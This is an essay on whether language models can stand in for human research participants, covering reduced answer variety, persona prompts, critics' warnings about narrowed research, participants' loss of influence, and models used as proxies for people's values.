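Wang and colleagues found flattening in all four models, which gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted each answer into one of five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo typically covered only three. When answering as nonbinary people, the models often described how hard it was when others ignored their pronouns. One real participant called the matter "a bit complicated" and used both "he" and "they".

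Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn. In training, a model scores better when it gives more probability to the words that come next in the text. They argue that this favors common answers and suppresses rare ones.

Training a model to predict text can't fully explain why its answers vary less than people's. Suppose 70% of a group's members would say A and 30% would say B. The usual penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that occurred. The average penalty is 0.61 if the model gives A a probability of 70% and 1.39 if it gives A 99%, and it is lowest when the model reproduces the 70/30 split. The lack of variation is much easier to explain once developers reward preferred answers. If A is rewarded 70% of the time and B 30%, a model that always says A is rewarded 70% of the time, but a model that keeps the 70/30 split is rewarded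 only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

The best evidence on where models lose the variety in people's answers comes from *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026). Ziaei took respondents from 12 countries in the World Values Survey and wrote a persona of about 60 words for each, including age, gender, country, religion and some general values. Models then predicted how these people had answered six questions. The last column divides the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of people's answers, so 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's.

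| Source of predictions | Exact matches | Spread relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, before further training | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 70B (the same Llama after training on example answers) | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.0% | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48.2% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 0.87 |
| Always the most common answer to the question | 52.6% | 0 |

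The raw Llama model's answers varied more than people's, so predicting text doesn't by itself reduce the variation within groups. When developers trained the model on example answers, it lost half of its spread and hardly became more accurate. That stage uses the same kind of penalty as the original training, so the examples are probably less varied than internet text. Ziaei also tried rewarding a small Qwen model for giving answers that were common among people in the same country. Its exact matches rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but its spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

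The flattening is also uneven. Raw Llama kept as much spread for non-WEIRD countries (1.22) as for WEIRD ones (1.21). After it was trained on example answers, the spread was 0.43 for non-WEIRD countries and 0.81 for WEIRD ones. Models from other companies, except the Qwen family, had similar gaps. Their average errors were about the same for both sets of countries, so a researcher who checked only average error would have missed the gaps in spread.

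Some loss of spread is unavoidable in this test, because Ziaei took each model's single most probable answer and two people who fit the same persona can still disagree. Even an ideal guesser who knew only the persona would keep about 0.31 of the spread, so a figure of 0.6 doesn't prove that a model is guessing badly. But a silicon sample made of best guesses will show too little disagreement. Perhaps more worrying, GPT-4o had a 60-word description of every respondent and was no more accurate than someone who always gave the most common answer.

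One of the questions was whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o answered 1 for everybody. Kenyans' average answer was 3.44, and they disagreed widely. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state how answers would be distributed and then drew answers from that distribution, the spread returned, but exact matches fell by 12 percentage points. Some drop is to be expected, because random draws match individuals less often than best guesses do. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a psychologist who wants to know how divided a population is, and the result supports Dillion and colleagues' decision to ask models for distributions in their 2026 follow-up.

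A simpler remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, but this works poorly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense at a temperature of 1.4, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

### Varying the answers without naming a group

Wang and colleagues argue that even an accurate persona prompt has a drawback: it treats a person's race or gender as the explanation for their answers, which can make differences between groups look fixed and inborn. They call this essentializing identity, and *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also lists it among the mistakes of researchers who would replace people with models. In one test, GPT-4 opened with "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man.

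Researchers often want only a wide range of ideas, such as ways people might misuse a new app. Wang and colleagues found that demographic labels were unnecessary for this. Prompts based on personality types, astrological signs, or invented personas with pets and favorite meals produced at least as wide a range of answers. These prompts avoid essentializing anyone, but the answers don't represent any population, so they are suitable for brainstorming and not for measuring opinion.

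A more demanding approach is to describe individuals in much greater detail. *Position* (2025), a paper in favor of social simulation, recommends prompts based on interviews to make answers less generic. It cites a project that built 1,052 simulated people from interviews with a representative sample of Americans. The simulations predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would get about 68% right. This strong result suggests that much of what persona prompts lack is detail about individuals, though the researchers had to interview each participant for two hours to get that detail.

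## What is lost when people are predicted instead of asked?

Some critics think psychologists would lose something by questioning a model instead of people, even if the model could predict every group's survey answers almost perfectly, disagreements included. M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, and Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, have developed this objection furthest. They posted the preprint *Should Large Language Models Replace Human Participants?* in 2023 and later broadened their argument to science as a whole.

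Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI. An Oracle summarizes the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate supplies data in place of people or other natural systems, a Quant analyzes large datasets, and an Arbiter reviews papers. They quote Dillion and colleagues' remark that models "can rapidly answer hundreds of questions without fatigue" as an example of enthusiasm for Surrogates.

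Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists who trust AI will think they understand more than they do, though they don't oppose all use of it in research. People who search the internet for explanations tend to mistake access to information for their own knowledge, and students overestimate what they know after answering test questions with AI help. It is a plausible inference that psychologists would make the same mistake with stand-ins, since scientists also overestimate how deeply they understand things.

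### What a model makes easy to study

A person's standpoint is the perspective they get from their social position and experience, and it can help them know certain things. A wheelchair user, for example, may notice that a survey about commuting has no question about broken elevators. A model carries the standpoints of its developers and its training text. Messeri and Crockett warn of an "illusion of objectivity", in which scientists believe that a model has no standpoint or can represent all of them. They compare this to an earlier period when most scientists had similar backgrounds and thought their shared outlook was neutral. The mistake became visible only after people with other backgrounds joined the profession.

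Researchers have measured both a WEIRD lean and flattening in models, so this worry has a basis. But standpoints matter for the choice of questions as well as for the answers. When a model stands in for participants, the researcher picks both the question and the persona, so nobody from outside the research team is there to point out what the survey is missing.

The other danger they describe is an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists mistake the questions that AI can help answer for all the questions worth asking. Online studies set a precedent. As they became popular in the social sciences, self-report questionnaires, which are easy to run online, became more common relative to measures of behavior. Stand-ins are even cheaper than online studies. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) cites a project in which researchers spent $2,125 on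 exploratory research with stand-ins and estimated that human participants would have cost $375,000.

Screening ideas with a model could narrow research. In an invented example, a lab has 100 ideas, half of which resemble published work, and ten ideas in each half are correct. The model's predictions support eight of the ten correct ideas in the familiar half but only two in the unfamiliar half. If the lab runs human studies only on the ideas the model supports, it will find eight familiar effects and two unfamiliar ones. It will not learn that the other ten ideas were correct, because nobody tested them. The lab could estimate the loss by running human studies on a few randomly chosen rejected ideas, though that would use up some of the savings.

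A language scientist writing in Nautilus describes helping, as a graduate student, to develop a method that tracked people's eye movements while they followed spoken instructions to handle real objects. Almost nothing was known then about how speech guides the eyes, so a language model would have had no relevant data to extrapolate from. This is a single success, reported by someone who worked on it, and many equally adventurous methods presumably fail. Still, a model trained on earlier findings is likely to be least useful for judging projects in areas where so little is known.

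### Simple tasks

Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, argue that stand-ins are more likely to make findings less general. Enthusiasts hope for the opposite, because stand-ins could simulate people and settings that psychologists seldom reach. But researchers decide whether to trust a stand-in by comparing it with the available human data, most of which come from simple tasks on a computer. A good match then encourages more studies of the same kind. Crockett and Messeri write, in a passage quoted by Nautilus, that the gap between "the complicated human and the tamed laboratory subject" widens as research moves from laboratory computers to online platforms to stand-ins.

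They propose that cognitive science is DEAD (Decontextualized, Engineered, Anonymized and Disembodied) as well as WEIRD. According to a post that Messeri (2025) shared, the label is meant to provoke. Messeri's own summary is that simulated subjects reveal more about the problems of existing research than about the promise of AI.

In the moral judgment study, GPT-3.5 could take the raters' place partly because researchers had already reduced taking part to reading a short description and choosing a number. The correlation of 0.95 between the model's ratings and the human ones therefore can't show whether people's ratings of someone who steals a parking space predict how they themselves behave in a crowded parking lot. The human ratings alone can't show this either, so this limitation isn't specific to the model. But using the savings to run more rating studies won't help psychologists find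 out.

### Whether better models would help

Messeri and Crockett expect these risks to outlast current models. The risks are social because they arise from how scientists choose questions and whom they trust. A more convincing stand-in may attract more unearned trust. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, accepts that AI will change but denies that the insights have "an expiration date".

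This seems right about trust but too strong about the narrowing of research. In the invented lab, a model that recognized eight of the ten correct ideas in each half would not change the balance between familiar and unfamiliar findings. GPT-4 did well at predicting survey experiments that were unpublished when its training data ended, which suggests that models can get closer to this, at least for one kind of study. Crockett also objects that companies change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Researchers can avoid that problem by using an open model and keeping a copy.

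Better models would not remove the need to collect the first human data on a new subject. They may also produce humanlike answers for reasons that aren't human. Nautilus gives the example of "um", which people say more often before rare words and complicated phrases because they have started a sentence before planning the end of it. A model could learn where people say "um" without having trouble planning a sentence. A psychologist could use such a model to predict pauses, but would learn little from its inner workings about why people pause.

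Improving a language model sometimes even makes its predictions of people worse. The language scientists Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen report that, until about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word also matched human reading times better. The relationship reversed with more powerful models. People slow down when a sentence strains their working memory, and models that can hold very long texts underestimate this difficulty.

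There is less evidence that stand-ins are already narrowing psychology. Crockett cites *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, a 2024 paper by Qianyue Hao and colleagues. It covers AI tools in science generally, so it makes the prediction about stand-ins more credible but doesn't test it.

### How far the criticism reaches the 2023 article

Critics often cite the 2023 article as a call to replace human participants. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, for instance, cites it as an example of AI systems "seen as a replacement for participants". D'Alessandro and Thompson describe it more fairly in *AI Surrogacy in Psychological Research*, calling its answer "guardedly affirmative" and its vision "circumscribed", and noting that later proposals have gone much further.

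Dillion and colleagues had already conceded several of the limits that Crockett and Messeri emphasize, including the populations that models miss. They also wrote that psychologists must still "plumb the depths of messy fleshy minds". Their remark about fatigue, which Messeri and Crockett quote, comes just before a paragraph on tasks that models are unsuited to. So the criticism that stand-ins seem to represent everyone applies much more to some of the enthusiasm around the article than to the article itself.

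The criticism that language models could narrow research does apply to Dillion, Tandon, Gu and Gray's advice to try out early ideas on a model, because at that stage a model can steer research toward what it already predicts well. They warned that a model's answers might be wrong or hard to interpret, but they didn't discuss what would happen to a field in which many labs consulted the same few models. If one lab wrongly rejects a good idea, the loss is small as long as other labs screen differently, but labs that all use the same model may all reject it.

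The preprint *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* replies to Crockett and Messeri. It calls their critique "correct but incomplete" because it does not distinguish between using language models to replace participants and using them to help researchers study a wider range of people. Cross-cultural studies are expensive, ordinary recruitment works badly in some marginalized communities, and historical populations cannot be recruited at all. The preprint argues that models can reduce these problems without replacing participants, provided researchers check the results with people.

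This distinction is useful, and Crockett may agree with most of it. Crockett's lab uses machine learning to analyze public discussion on social media, and Crockett writes that language models have opened up questions that were out of reach a few years ago. A model can help psychologists ask Ethiopians by translating a questionnaire into Amharic, but not by filling it in "as an Ethiopian." Historical populations are the hardest case. If a model sorts 18th-century letters by topic, it is a tool, and historians can check its work against the letters. If the same model answers a personality test as one of the letter writers, it has become a stand-in, and nobody is alive to check its answers.

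### What participants get from taking part

The losses discussed so far are to science. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) ask what participants lose. They reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that proposed substituting models for people in research or technology development. Of the 16 proposals, 14 gave greater speed or scale as a reason, and eight gave lower costs. They judged ten proposals to be in favor of substitution, five mixed and one critical. They rated the 2023 article by Dillion and colleagues as mixed, with speed as its only stated motive.

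These counts show that most of what attracts people to substitution concerns efficiency. They don't measure how divided researchers are, because Agnew and colleagues started with eight prominent proposals, followed citations to find more, and left out papers that discussed substitution without testing it.

Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing participants with language models conflicts with three purposes of participation: representing people's interests, giving them some power over what researchers and developers do, and letting researchers understand them by engaging with them. Half of the proposals to replace participants promised more diverse data, but on this view, simulating varied personas adds variety to a dataset without involving any of the people it is meant to include.

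How much people lose depends on what participation offered them. Someone who rates a few dozen sentences online for a small payment has almost no power over the study, so being replaced by a model takes little away. The loss is much greater when a company designing software for blind people replaces its blind testers. A tester can say that the company is solving the wrong problem, refuse to go on, or complain publicly about the product. Even if a model predicted the testers' ratings perfectly, they would lose this power to interfere. Agnew and colleagues leave room for AI that supports participation, which might include a tool that lets testers comment in their own language.

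### Predicting, endorsing and deciding

The power to interfere matters most when someone plans to act on the answers. This is the case with a value proxy, which is a model's judgment used in place of people's own to decide what they value or what an AI system should do. For example, a developer might ask a model which of two chatbot replies people would find more ethical, and train the chatbot on the model's answer.

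Someone who uses a language model as a proxy for people's values may be claiming that it predicts what people would say, or that it identifies what they would endorse on reflection, after hearing the facts and the objections. The strongest claim is that the model's output has the authority to settle the matter. The correlation of 0.95 is evidence only for the claim about prediction.

When GPT-4o answered the survey question about wife-beating on behalf of respondents, it rejected the practice every time, even for Kenyans, who were divided. That was a poor prediction, but it is much better guidance than an accurate average for a chatbot advising a married couple in Nairobi, and many Kenyans would surely agree. Making a model better at predicting people's answers can therefore make it a worse guide to how an AI system should behave. However, a developer who overrides the survey is making a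 moral judgment rather than deferring to Kenyans' stated values, and should admit it.

In a 2025 follow-up, Dillion and colleagues moved from prediction toward advice and found that people rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above an expert ethicist's. This is mainly evidence about endorsement, and it is weak evidence, because people who like advice on first reading may not still accept it after a week of argument. The model's writing style may also have raised its ratings. D'Alessandro and Thompson note that people often prefer models' text to the work of human experts, in areas from poetry to talk therapy, apparently because it is fluent and easy to digest.

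If a model gives better advice than most people would, its advice is a poor guide to what most people would say, so the result is only weak evidence about how well models predict people. D'Alessandro and Thompson describe a similar problem with tests of emotional intelligence, on which six models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. Those models would be bad stand-ins for the people who took the test, even though they might make good advisers on the situations in it.

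Matching people's verdicts is also different from moral competence, which includes recognizing what makes an act right or wrong and noticing when that changes. GPT-4o-mini showed one sign of the difference when it rated the two prisoner scenarios almost identically. D'Alessandro and Thompson report another from a study by Abdurahman and colleagues, which compared GPT-3.5's judgments in six moral domains with people's. People's judgments about purity and loyalty were positively correlated, but GPT-3.5's were negatively correlated. Newer models may do better, but a value proxy still has to handle cases that nobody has rated, where developers depend on its grasp of the reasons.

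### Opinions that change

Moral opinion changes after a model is trained, but the model stays the same, a further difficulty that Harding and colleagues raised in 2023. A model trained only on text from 1960 would presumably predict many of that decade's judgments about homosexuality and get today's badly wrong. Developers can retrain a model, but they need new expressions of human opinion to train it on, and someone has to keep collecting them.

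An out-of-date model is a source of error for a psychologist, but a more serious problem for an institution that acts on the model's answers. Moral change usually starts with a minority, and a model that understates how much people disagree is likely to leave out that minority's views. People also change their minds partly because somebody asks them what they think, argues with them or makes them defend a position. An institution that consults a model of past opinion skips that process, and might keep applying a view that its members would have given up if they had discussed it.

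Even a model that tracked every change would lack authority. If a pollster could forecast a referendum exactly, the government would still have to hold the vote, because voters can be persuaded during the campaign and only the vote authorizes the government to act. People can delegate such decisions, as shareholders do when they let someone vote for them. But a delegate's authority comes from being appointed by people who can withdraw the appointment, not from predicting their choices accurately.

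### Models in place of people's preferences

AI developers have used models in place of people for years. Chatbots are commonly trained by having people compare pairs of answers and rewarding the chatbot for the kind they prefer. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed having a model make many of these comparisons, guided by written principles. According to Agnew and colleagues, one advantage Bai and colleagues gave was that developers could change the objective without collecting new human labels. This saves time, but it also removes a chance for people to disagree with the new objective, and it leaves authority with the developers who write the principles, whatever the model predicts about everyone else.

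Raphael Koster and colleagues (2025) studied collective decisions using neural networks trained on people's behavior instead of a language model. They looked at a common-pool resource problem, in which several people draw on a shared stock and can exhaust it by taking too much. As D'Alessandro and Thompson explain, researchers record many people performing a task and train networks to behave as those people did, mistakes included. A second AI system then tries out policies on these "behavioral clones" and learns which best produce a chosen result, such as sustainable use of the stock. Finally, the researchers test the resulting policy on new human participants, and can use the new data to improve the clones.

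This is a good use of prediction because the clones make it possible to try far more policies than real groups could sit through, so they aren't replacing people the researchers would otherwise have asked. The last step also protects against a policy that works only on clones. But the researchers chose the result that the system maximized, and a policy can sustain the stock while some participants think it unfair. The clones learned from how people played, which doesn't show whether those people would have chosen that goal or accepted the policy as a rule for their own community, so the researchers would have to ask them.
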